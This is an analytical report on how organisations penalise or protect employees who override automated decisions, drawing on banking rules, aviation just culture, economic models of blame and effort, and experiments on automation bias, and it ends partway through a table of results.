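# Penalising or protecting staff who override automated decisions

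## What it means to override an automated decision, and who pays for it

Banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use software to decide cases or recommend decisions, and many of them let an employee reject the result. A person with authority over a case overrides the software when they replace its decision or recommendation with their own. The employer decides how much time the person has, what they must write down, how an override counts in their performance figures, and what happens if they turn out to be wrong. Harsh rules risk discouraging staff from correcting the software's mistakes, while generous ones risk encouraging overrides that introduce new mistakes.

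Suppose a household insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for water damage because it has classed the leak as gradual, and the policy covers only sudden ones. The file also contains a plumber's note describing a burst pipe, and the claims reviewer thinks the software is probably wrong. She has two minutes for the case and sixty more waiting. She can accept the refusal with one click, override it and approve the payment, or escalate the case to someone more senior or expert. Overriding requires a written justification that her supervisor may read. Escalating removes the case from her queue, but it adds to someone else's and may give her a reputation for indecision.

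She may have more or less real power to do any of this. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility when organisations use large language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. It defines an escalation pathway as including a trigger, a named recipient and a response time. It also distinguishes ceremonial review, where a person merely signs off, from substantive review, where they question the evidence and the reasoning. It lists the institution's willingness to bear the cost of an override among the things that oversight depends on but cannot guarantee. If the insurer will not bear that cost, the reviewer will work unpaid minutes, have worse figures or get into trouble with her manager.

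Consumer lending has precise terms for different kinds of override. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a handbook for American bank examiners, defines them in a chapter on loan approval dated March 2007. A low-side override approves an applicant who falls short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override declines one who meets them. The manual also sorts overrides by their grounds. An informational override is based on facts that the scoring process did not include, a policy override on a special rule that management has made for certain applications, and an intuitional override on judgement alone. If the insurer's software never had the plumber's note, the reviewer's override is informational and easy to defend. If the software did take account of the note and still classed the leak as gradual, she is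 putting her own reading above the system's, and her override is harder to defend.

### The four possible results

The software is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides, which gives four results.

| Result | In the water-damage claim | Who bears the harm | Who usually takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | The leak was gradual; the reviewer lets the refusal stand | Nobody, though the claimant may be unhappy | Nobody |
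| Accepted error | The pipe burst; the reviewer lets the refusal stand | The claimant, who loses money the policy promised | Often nobody, because the error stays hidden; if it comes out, the software, its supplier or the reviewer who signed |
| Correct override | The pipe burst; the reviewer pays the claim | Nobody, though the reviewer has spent time on it | Nobody, though the override may still count against the reviewer's figures |
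| Wrong override | The leak was gradual; the reviewer pays the claim | The insurer and, through premiums, its other customers | The reviewer, by name |

Who is harmed by a mistake depends on what the software recommended. Had it recommended payment, wrongly accepting the advice would have cost the insurer money, and wrongly overriding it would have denied an honest claimant the payment. The blame column is a rough guide to common practice, and managers, juries and professional bodies do not all divide blame in the same way.

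*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to a reviewer who approves wrong outputs at the rate one would expect of a busy person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the reviewer takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. According to that work, the organisation remains responsible despite the reviewer's approval, and a run of bad approvals is evidence that it designed its oversight badly. The organisation can still discipline the reviewer.

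The table simplifies in two ways. It suits yes-or-no decisions, but many automated outputs are amounts, such as a sum of money, a number of days in a care home or a risk score. The software and the person can both get an amount wrong, so it is more useful to ask which of them came closer. The table also treats "wrong" as a matter of fact, but organisations often learn only how things turned out. If a bank lends to a sound borrower who then loses her job and can't repay, the decision to lend may still have been a good one.

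A reviewer who expects blame for a wrong override, but none for accepting the system's error, has a reason not to override until she is very sure. Her override threshold is how likely she must think a system error is before overriding is worthwhile for her. Simple arithmetic on the losses she expects from each choice gives this threshold.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

An accepted error can come from what psychologists and engineers call automation bias, the tendency to use an automated output as a substitute for checking the evidence oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses examples from the cockpit to illustrate the two kinds of mistake it produces. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a wrong instruction in an automated checklist.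 An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, though the altimeter in front of him showed the drift. In the insurer's office, refusing the burst-pipe claim on the software's advice would be a commission error, and paying an unflagged claim whose repair invoice predates the flood would be an omission error.

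Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake of this kind as automation bias only if evidence contradicting the system was within reach. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when nothing on his instruments contradicts it has been unlucky. They also suggest that errors due to an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, which matters for a reviewer who has two minutes per claim. They distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and still defers to the machine. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with too much trust.

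Neither form describes an employee who reads the plumber's note, concludes that the software is wrong and clicks "accept" because an override would hurt her bonus. Her trust in the software is well judged, so training her to be more sceptical or displaying the evidence more clearly would change nothing. An accepted error is any wrong automated decision that a person let stand, whatever the reason, so the term covers more than automation bias. The record shows the same click either way, which makes it hard to tell whether an employee trusted the software too much or accepted a decision she believed was wrong.

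Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is people's resistance to algorithms that forecast better than humans do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and illustrates it with a drive to work. A driver who leaves his usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late shrugs it off, but if his satnav had made the same mistake, he might stop trusting it. Older writing on automation uses "disuse" for something similar, the failure to use a system that is more reliable than its operator believes. Algorithm aversion leads to wrong overrides, in which a person replaces a correct automated decision with a worse one. A single wrong override does not prove aversion, just as a single accepted error does not prove automation bias, because a careful reviewer with good reasons will sometimes be wrong.

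### What an employer can choose

Under the harshest policy, an employer can warn, demote or dismiss staff for overriding the system, either every time they do it or only when the override proves mistaken. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), another chapter of the examiners' manual, makes a serious argument for keeping overrides rare. A bank picks a cut-off score to hold its losses at a chosen level. If staff keep lending below it, the bank in effect has no cut-off, and it can no longer measure whether its scoring system works. The FDIC therefore wants "considerable caution" about overrides where the system predicts losses well, but it allows for temporary rises, for instance while a bank is moving to a new system and is not yet confident in it.

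An adherence target is a performance goal that measures how closely staff follow the system's output. Employers enforce it through appraisals and bonuses, without needing a disciplinary hearing. One American health insurer allowed a gap of at most 1 percent between its staff's results and the software's predictions. A plain adherence target counts correct and wrong overrides equally against the employee.

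Other employers allow overrides but ask for a written reason. The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) requires this of the banks it supervises when they use models. Staff must document and justify an override and get approval at the right level of authority, and the risk department must review any override from the business side before it takes effect. The board receives reports on overrides. The teams that build and validate the model must study the reasons for overrides to work out whether a weakness in the model caused them. The CBUAE also forbids banks to ignore an approved model's outputs when these are commercially disappointing, since someone with a sales target has a motive to override that has nothing to do with the model's accuracy. But requiring a written reason makes overriding more work than accepting, so a tired employee will lean towards accepting even if nobody criticises overrides.

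Equal review is meant to remove that tilt. The employer chooses cases to check regardless of whether the employee accepted or overrode the automated decision, and asks for the same explanation of their reasoning either way. This costs more than checking only overrides, because employees usually accept far more decisions than they override.

A protected override is one that a person makes in good faith and cannot be punished for under the rules, even if it proves mistaken. Aviation has a similar idea called just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes this policy law for civil aviation. Front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive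 acts are not tolerated." Because the standard depends on experience and training, a captain with twenty years' experience has less room for error than a trainee.

Much of the protection in aviation's just culture rules applies to reporting. *Just Culture Body*, from Luxembourg's civil aviation authority (DAC), explains that an employer may not sanction staff for reporting a safety event, or sanction a person mentioned in the report, except for gross negligence or a deliberate breach of the rules. An employer that borrows just culture for automated decisions could protect staff who report a bad decision without protecting those who make one, or the reverse. The definition of just culture also covers omissions, so an employee who honestly accepted a wrong output has the same claim to leniency as one who honestly overrode a right one. A rule that protects only overrides goes further than just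 culture and deliberately favours one of the two choices.

One of the more generous policies an employer can adopt is to reward staff for catching errors, with money or with credit in their appraisals. Someone then has to establish which overrides were correct, and the employer has to accept that the reward will lead staff to report more errors, some with little evidence.

Employers can combine these regimes, but some of them conflict. For example, an employer may promise in its handbook that nobody will be penalised for a good-faith override, but include an adherence target in its appraisal form. Employees will probably give more weight to the target.

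All the regimes involve a choice between judging people on how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) and on how they reached it (process accountability). Suppose the reviewer reads the plumber's note, telephones the plumber, pays the claim and later learns that he lied. An employer who judges outcomes will hold the loss against her, but one who judges process will not. If she had instead refused the claim without opening the file and happened to be right, only the employer who judges process would fault her. Many organisations mix the two approaches.

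Process accountability ranges from loose, where a person only has to give a sensible account of their reasoning, to tight, where the employer prescribes every step. An adherence target is near the tight end because it treats following the software as the correct procedure. Advice to "judge staff on process" can therefore encourage or discourage overriding, depending on whether the approved process is to weigh the evidence or to follow the output.

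### Why an override is easier to see than an acceptance

When a reviewer overrides an automated decision, the log records the disagreement and usually who made the override, when and why. The record of an acceptance looks the same whether the reviewer spent two minutes on the file or two seconds. Ordinary lending statistics reflect this difference. The FDIC lists the override rate, the high-side override rate and the low-side override rate among the standard measures of a loan-approval department, but it lists no matching rate for recommendations that staff accepted and should have rejected. Nobody could compute that rate without reopening the accepted files. The FDIC also values tracking exceptions, meaning loans that depart from the bank's own policy, partly because it "helps hold staff accountable for policy compliance."

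Some invented figures show how this can fall on a good reviewer. Suppose she handles 1,000 claims, of which the software gets 50 wrong. She overrides 40 decisions, 30 rightly and 10 wrongly, and accepts the other 960, of which 20 are wrong. Without her the insurer would have made 50 mistakes, and with her it made 30. A manager who checks only the override log finds her 10 wrong overrides but none of the 20 errors she accepted. If he also checks the acceptances, he may notice that a quarter of her overrides were wrong, against about 2 percent of her acceptances, and tell her to override less. That would be bad advice, because most of the acceptances were easy claims that the software had right, while she overrode only where she had doubts. If all errors cost about the same, the relevant comparison is between the 30 decisions her overrides corrected and the 10 they spoiled.

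The manager in this example reads the log because it is short and because each entry is a disagreement that somebody ought to settle. He need not have anything against overriding. If he drew one claim in twenty at random from the whole 1,000, he would expect to get 48 acceptances and two overrides. On average, these would include about one accepted error and half a wrong override, the same two-to-one ratio as in the full set. Even then, the acceptances would be harder to judge. An override gives him two conflicting answers to compare and often a written reason to examine. When the reviewer has accepted the software's answer, the manager must build the objection himself, with that answer in front of him and the same temptation to trust it that the reviewer had.

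The visibility of a mistaken override also depends on its direction. After a low-side override, the bank has a loan on its books, and everyone can see if the borrower defaults. After a high-side override there is no loan, and the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The FDIC expects managers to compare the performance of exception loans with that of loans made within the guidelines, which is a sensible check on generosity but cannot detect a mistaken refusal. A loan officer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore override in the cautious direction. The FDIC does list extremely low or non-existent exception volumes among its warning signs, but only because the bank's policy may be too vague for anyone to breach. It does not mention that staff may have stopped objecting.

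When an employee accepts a wrong automated decision, the error comes to light mainly if the person affected appeals or the employee admits it. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty with mishaps that leave no wreckage. *Just Culture*, by the Luxembourg aviation authority DAC, justifies protecting staff on the grounds that such events generally become known only if the people involved report them.

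## Theory: when a sensible employee accepts a decision they doubt

An employee can sensibly accept a decision she thinks is probably wrong, because checking takes effort and her employer may blame her more for one kind of mistake than for another. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both pressures. They mostly assume that she judges probabilities well and weighs what she stands to gain or lose, so their models describe what her incentives favour, which may differ from what she does.

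### Effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a person whose only obstacle to solving a case herself is the effort it takes. She sees an AI system's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case herself. P_AI is the probability that the system's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that hers would be right if she did the work. She receives a reward γ if the final answer is correct and a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving the case herself takes effort λ, whether or not she gets it right.

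If she accepts, she can expect P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β. If she solves the case herself, she can expect P_H(γ + β) − β − λ. Comparing the two and dividing by γ + β gives the rule that she accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The sum γ + β is how much better off she is personally when the final answer is right rather than wrong. Suppose this is 10p, solving a case takes effort worth 2p to her, and she gets 80 percent of cases right. The fraction is then 0.02/0.10, or 0.20, so she accepts any answer with at least a 60 percent chance of being right. In 100 cases where the system is 65 percent reliable, she accepts 35 wrong answers, when she would have made only 20 errors by solving the cases herself.

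Holstein and colleagues propose paying the employee a bonus when she solves a case independently and gets it right. A bonus of θ is worth θ × P_H to her on average, so a bonus of λ/P_H exactly repays her effort, and she then accepts the system's answer only when the system is at least as accurate as she is. In the example the bonus is 2.5p, which she collects 80 percent of the time. She can earn it even if her answer matches the system's, so she is not being paid to disagree. But she can also copy the system's answer and claim the bonus, as some participants did when Holstein and colleagues tried it.

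An employer would struggle to set the bonus correctly, because effort and accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and cases. If the bonus stays at 2.5p but an easy case takes only 1p of effort, the employee will solve it herself unless the system is at least 90 percent reliable. So she will redo the work of a system that is right 85 percent of the time, although she is right only 80 percent of the time.

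The rule also ignores the cost of her time, because it counts any deference to a less accurate system as a distortion. An insurer that pays for that time might sensibly tolerate a few more errors on very small claims. Deference is harder to defend when her own stake is 10p and the claimant's is several thousand pounds. If her stake rose to £1, the same 2p of effort would lower the point at which she accepts by only two percentage points.

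### Blame

In that model, a wrong answer has the same consequences for the employee whether it was hers or the system's. The claims reviewer with the plumber's note may face very different consequences for the two mistakes. This report's own derivation, below, adds these differences to the model using the same kind of arithmetic.

Let q be the chance, in her judgement, that the system is wrong. A is the blame she expects for an accepted error, O the blame for a wrong override, c the effort of overriding, and g the credit for catching an error. Accepting costs her qA on average. Overriding costs her c in every case, plus O if the system was right, minus g if it was wrong, which comes to c + (1 − q)O − qg. She therefore does better to override when

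q > (O + c)/(A + O + g).

The right-hand side is her override threshold. Only the relative sizes of the quantities matter, so the unit is arbitrary. In the table, g is zero.

| Treatment of mistakes | A | O | c | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Heavier blame for wrong overrides | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Heavier blame for accepted errors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
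| Equal blame, plus a penalty of 1 for every override | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

When wrong overrides carry heavier blame, a reviewer who is 90 percent sure that the pipe burst still refuses the claim. This can happen even if the handbook sets the same punishment for both mistakes. Suppose wrong overrides always come to light, but accepted errors do so only one time in five. Her expected blame is then 1 for a wrong override and 0.2 for an accepted error, and her threshold for overriding is 0.92.

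The last row gives a threshold above 1, which no probability can exceed, so she never overrides, even when she is certain. A strict adherence target can have this effect.

Credit can offset lopsided blame. In the second row, a credit of 1 for each error she catches would lower the threshold from 0.92 to 0.50. If all blame were removed and no credit added, accepting would carry no penalty, but overriding would still take extra work, counted here as 0.1. An employee who considered only her own interests would then never override. Real employees often care about the claimant, and their guilt about accepting an error would replace some of the missing A. Still, a promise not to punish overrides does not itself give employees a reason to do the extra work.

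### The threshold that does the least harm

Her employer and the public should care about the harm each mistake does. If H_A is the harm of an accepted error and H_O the harm of a wrong override, accepting does qH_A of harm on average and overriding does (1 − q)H_O. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the threshold that minimises harm is

H_O/(H_A + H_O).

If accepting a wrong refusal and overturning a correct one are equally harmful, the reviewer should overturn a refusal when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.5. Under equal blame, she overturns refusals only above 0.55, which is close. If accepting a wrong refusal is four times as harmful, the correct threshold falls to 0.2. Equal blame then discourages overturning far too much, because she accepts refusals that she thinks have a 40 percent chance of being wrong, when she should overturn them.

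Protection can also go too far. The threshold of 0.25 in the third row of the table suits an office where accepted errors do three times as much harm as wrong overrides. Where the harms are equal, it leads to bad decisions. In 100 cases with a 40 percent chance of system error, the reviewer overrides every time, which prevents 40 accepted errors but makes 60 wrong overrides. Heavier blame for wrong overrides causes the opposite problem. In 100 cases with an 80 percent chance of error, she accepts every time and lets 80 errors stand, when overriding would have produced 20 mistakes.

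If a wrong override does four times the harm of an accepted error, the best threshold for overriding is a 0.8 probability that the decision is wrong, and staff who are blamed equally for both mistakes will override too readily. When effort is negligible and there is no credit, blame in proportion to harm gives exactly the right threshold. An employer could achieve this by blaming wrong overrides less or by checking acceptances more, but it has to know which mistake does more harm.

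### Passing the case upwards

Her third option is to escalate. Suppose that escalating means a loss of e in time and reputation but frees her from blame for the result. With equal blame of 1 and overriding effort of 0.1, her expected loss is q if she accepts, 1.1 − q if she overrides, and e if she escalates. At e = 0.3 she escalates when q is between 0.3 and 0.8, accepts below that range and overrides above it. At e = 0.6 she never escalates, because one of the other two options always has a smaller expected loss.

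An employee may not escalate even when she would lose little by doing so. With A at 0.2 and O at 1, she never loses more than 0.2 by accepting, so she has no reason to take a loss of 0.3 to consult a senior colleague. A flat penalty on overrides has the opposite effect. If she loses an extra 1 for every override and 0.3 for escalating, she escalates every case where q is above 0.3, including those where she is certain the system is wrong. Her supervisor's queue then fills with cases she could have settled herself.

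### Recommendations that change preferences

A recommendation gives the employee information, which should change what they believe. It also sets a default, and departing from a default may make a mistake feel worse or get the employee into more trouble. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) separates these two effects.

In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing or releasing a defendant before trial. Needless caution brings a loss of c_I, and a risk that goes badly brings a loss of c_II. She should take the risky action when the probability of a bad outcome is no more than c_I/(c_I + c_II). But if the algorithm recommends the safe action, she expects an extra loss Δ if she rejects the advice and the outcome is bad. Her cut-off then falls to c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ). If c_I and c_II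 are both 1 and Δ is 2, it falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A judge who has already taken account of the algorithm's information, and puts the risk at 40 percent, now jails a defendant she would otherwise have released.

The extra loss makes people follow recommendations more often. In the model, this never improves decisions and often makes them worse, because people make less use of knowledge the algorithm lacks. The effect is largest in hard cases, where any choice may go wrong, and disappears when people are sure of the answer. Giving a recommendation can even be worse than giving none. A flat penalty for every departure from the recommendation is harsher still, because people may then follow advice they know is wrong.

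McLaughlin and Spiess trace the extra loss partly to institutions. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice claim if the patient is harmed, and a manager can more easily explain a disappointing hire who tested well. The economist Alex Albright has examined bail decisions for this kind of effect. The other source is psychological, as people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and mind losses from it more than they value gains. If the judge feels such losses twice as strongly, Δ is 1 and her cut-off falls to a third, even if nobody would punish her. Legal or disciplinary protection would not remove this psychological part of the effect.

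They propose that the algorithm recommend "safe" or "risky" only where there is high confidence that this will improve on the unaided decision, and leave the other cases to the person without a default. They prove that, if the cases are chosen suitably, this does at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. The proof assumes that an error made without a recommendation brings no extra loss. An insurer would lose the benefit if it withheld its software's verdict and then blamed reviewers for failing to guess it.

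### Liability and the decision to consult an AI at all

A doctor can sometimes avoid disagreeing with an AI system by not consulting it. Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* models a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. Under what they describe as prevailing legal practice, the standard treatment shields her from liability, while the nonstandard one exposes her to it if the patient is harmed. That exposure is lower if the AI recommended the nonstandard treatment and higher if it recommended against it. Courts can see what the AI recommended, so consulting it creates evidence for or against her.

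The doctor in the model cares about her patient, but also about fees and lawsuits. If an insurer pays her each time she uses the AI, she may consult it even when she is nearly certain that the nonstandard treatment is right, and then ignore its answer. Harm is unlikely in these easy cases, so the fee outweighs the small risk that the AI's advice will count against her in court. As her doubt grows, that risk grows while the fee stays the same, so she may stop consulting the AI in these harder cases. She uses it again only when she is uncertain enough to follow its answer.

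A more accurate AI can make this worse, because it is more likely to have advised against a treatment that fails. If she plans to prescribe the nonstandard treatment whatever the AI recommends, consulting it increases her expected liability by an amount proportional to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the AI's accuracy. Raising the accuracy from 70 to 90 percent doubles that increase.

Dai and Singh also examine a proposal to make the AI's recommendation the new standard of care. A doctor who followed it would not be liable, and one who departed from it in either direction would be liable for harm. In the blame formula, A would be zero and the threshold at least 1, so only her concern for the patient would lead her to override. But they find that neither legal scheme is better for every patient, because switching from one to the other reduces underuse of the AI for some patients and increases it for others.

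The system's manufacturer may also take part of the blame. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque system. If she sides with the system, she is not liable when it is right, and the manufacturer may share or bear all of the liability when it is wrong. She may therefore gain by siding with the system even when its accuracy is low. If sharing halved her blame for an accepted error, from 1 to 0.5, her threshold for overriding the system would rise from 0.55 to 0.73. The strength of this incentive depends on the law. Under Dai and Singh's prevailing scheme, a doctor who gives nonstandard treatment on an AI's advice remains liable, though less so.

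### The case for limiting discretion

So far we have assumed that the employee judges the odds well and wants roughly what her employer wants. Economists who study delegation drop the second assumption and ask when an employer should leave a decision to someone who is better informed but has different goals.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives a precise condition. Suppose an insurer wants to pay a claim when the chance that it is valid exceeds 50 percent, while the reviewer, who dislikes refusing people, wants to pay when it exceeds 30 percent. They disagree about claims between those two figures. The software puts a claim at 40 percent, and the reviewer can learn more from the file.

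If what she learns will move the estimate to either 20 or 70 percent, the insurer should let her decide. She will refuse in the first case and pay in the second, as the insurer would have done with the same information. Across 100 such claims, she will make 24 mistakes, compared with 40 under automatic refusal. But if what she learns can move the estimate only to 35 or 45 percent, she will pay every time, and 60 of the 100 payments will be mistaken. Delegation is therefore worth it only when her private information is strong enough to outweigh her bias, so that it can lead her to either decision and the employer would agree with both.

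On this reasoning, requiring a human to make every final decision will worsen some decisions. However, Xu assumes that the employer knows how biased the employee is and how good her information is, and that it cannot tie her rewards to the result. An employer that can adjust blame and credit has another way to align her choices with its interests.

A firm can also limit discretion without forbidding overrides. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) studies a manager who sees test scores, forms her own impressions at interview, and may be biased. In some circumstances, the firm's best contract lets her hire any group whose average score is high enough. With a required average of 70, she could hire someone who scored 55 alongside two people who scored 80. She has to save her overrides for the applicants she feels most strongly about, but no single override counts as an offence.

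An employer that knows the direction of its staff's bias, but not how often each kind of case will arise, might also randomly vary how much discretion staff have. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that this limits the employer's regret across the possible cases better than any fixed rule. The employee sometimes has to keep to a default and sometimes may choose within a higher range. Staff and claimants might find this randomness hard to accept, and the model does not account for that.

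Bias can also justify a penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that pressure to follow recommendations may improve decisions when staff weigh the two mistakes differently from the designer. A reviewer might count a wrongly refused claim as a loss of 1, a wrongly paid one as a loss of 0.2, and the effort of overriding as a loss of 0.1. She then overrides a refusal when she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 0.25. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that threshold is too low, and a penalty of 0.3 on every override raises it to the right level, 0.5. But for a colleague who counts each mistake as a loss of 1, the same penalty raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.70, and he begins to accept errors that he used to correct.

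## Experiments on accountability and pay

If the arithmetic above is right, people should override more often when accepting an error has worse consequences for them, or when they are rewarded for catching one. Researchers have tested this by giving people an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong and varying what they stand to gain or lose from their answers. In older experiments, researchers mostly told participants that they would have to account for their performance. More recently, they have paid participants for correct answers or for working out a case without help.

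### Flight simulators and a faulty assistant

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published two influential studies of simulated flight in 1999 and 2000. In the first, they tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, 80 students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

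The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about eleven more right among the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer among the other twelve. An employer would be right to introduce an aid like this one, and would get even better results if staff kept checking the gauges.

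The students thought the aid missed some events. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of them, when the true figure was 94 percent. But those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This correlation suggested that handing the responsibility back might help, though it doesn't prove that feeling less responsible caused the errors.

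Skitka and her team next tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs. They told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and for half of the crews they added the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did working in pairs. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to guard against it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

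In the 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made participants accountable for their work with the aid. Accountability for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced automation bias, according to the summary in *Check the box!* (2023), a later experiment on recruitment. These participants verified the aid's recommendations more often. The kind of accountability probably matters, since someone who answers only for speed has no extra reason to check the gauges.

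Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, raises two doubts about applying such results at work. The researcher in the earlier studies posed as an authority figure and stayed throughout, whereas most employees do not have a supervisor beside them. The experiments were also short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. The result is hard to interpret because people who believe that nobody is collecting data may simply stop trying. Sharing resources in a game is also quite different from rejecting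 a machine's decision.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits to fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and less likely to make errors.

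Mosier and colleagues found this second pattern by looking back through their data, so it can't show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. One possible explanation for the lack of effect from imposed accountability is that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and their own lives depend on their decisions, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation may add very little. A student who has volunteered for course credit starts with much less at stake. If this explanation is right, an employer should expect new accountability rules to have more effect where staff currently answer to nobody than where they already have a strong professional culture.

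The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for employers who plan to judge staff by asking them afterwards how they reached a decision. A claims reviewer who accepted an automated refusal after glancing at the file could honestly report having read evidence that the file does not contain. Her explanation is more useful if she writes it before she knows anyone has questioned the decision, and if her manager checks it against the file.

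### Telling people that they are responsible

Many organisations remind staff in writing that the final decision is theirs. *Check the box!* tested such a reminder on 93 people, nearly all of them students, who played the part of recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard scored ten applicants and participants chose the best five. Each set of scores contained three deliberate errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and it underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the more detailed pages about each applicant.

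One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible. The third group scored 3.5 out of 5 on this measure, against 2.6 for the first. But they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the group that read it opened about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent about twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.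 They were also more satisfied with their choices, although the choices were no better.

Every group picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so the task left little room for better choices. Across all groups, participants who looked at more detail chose better. The experiment may also have understated the effect of responsibility, since people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say. Still, an employer has little reason to think that adding "you are responsible for this decision" to the screen will make staff look more closely, and the message may mainly determine who takes the blame.

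### Answering for the method or for the result

*Check the box!* offers another explanation for the disappointing result, based on research from the 1990s in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. This is plausible because a reviewer who knows only that a bad result will count against her may worry more without doing anything differently. If she has to explain her reasoning, she needs to look for reasons, and she may find the plumber's note as she does.

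However, the explanation doesn't fit the recruitment experiment well, because the third group did expect to explain their reasoning. It also doesn't easily explain why accountability for accurate decisions worked in the flight simulations. The two kinds of accountability were perhaps hard to separate there. Unlike most employees, participants had gauges that were always right, so anyone who wanted an accurate answer knew which procedure would produce it.

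Outcome accountability can even work better than process accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

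Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right and can learn from it. In the claims office, the overrides that come to light are mostly wrong ones, so staff held accountable for results would in practice answer mainly for those. Outcome accountability therefore looks most suitable where the employer already practises equal review.

### Paying people to work a case out themselves

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online to test the bonus they had derived in theory. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI system's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer with a click or choose a category themselves on another screen, which did not show the AI's answer. The researchers selected ten photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on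 which the AI usually did better, and ten on which the two were about equal.

They divided the participants equally between three pay schemes, each worth at most £1.80:

- Standard pay was 6p for every correct answer, whether the participant had accepted it from the AI or worked it out.
- The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the photograph independently.
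- The targeted bonus scheme also paid 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for solving independently, but offered the bonus only where the AI had low confidence.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs: share of AI answers accepted | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| All photographs: accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| People usually better: share accepted | 0.221 | 0.154 | 0.131 |
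| People usually better: accuracy | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| AI usually better: share accepted | 0.734 | 0.297 | 0.523 |
| AI usually better: accuracy | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| About equal: share accepted | 0.485 | 0.177 | 0.324 |
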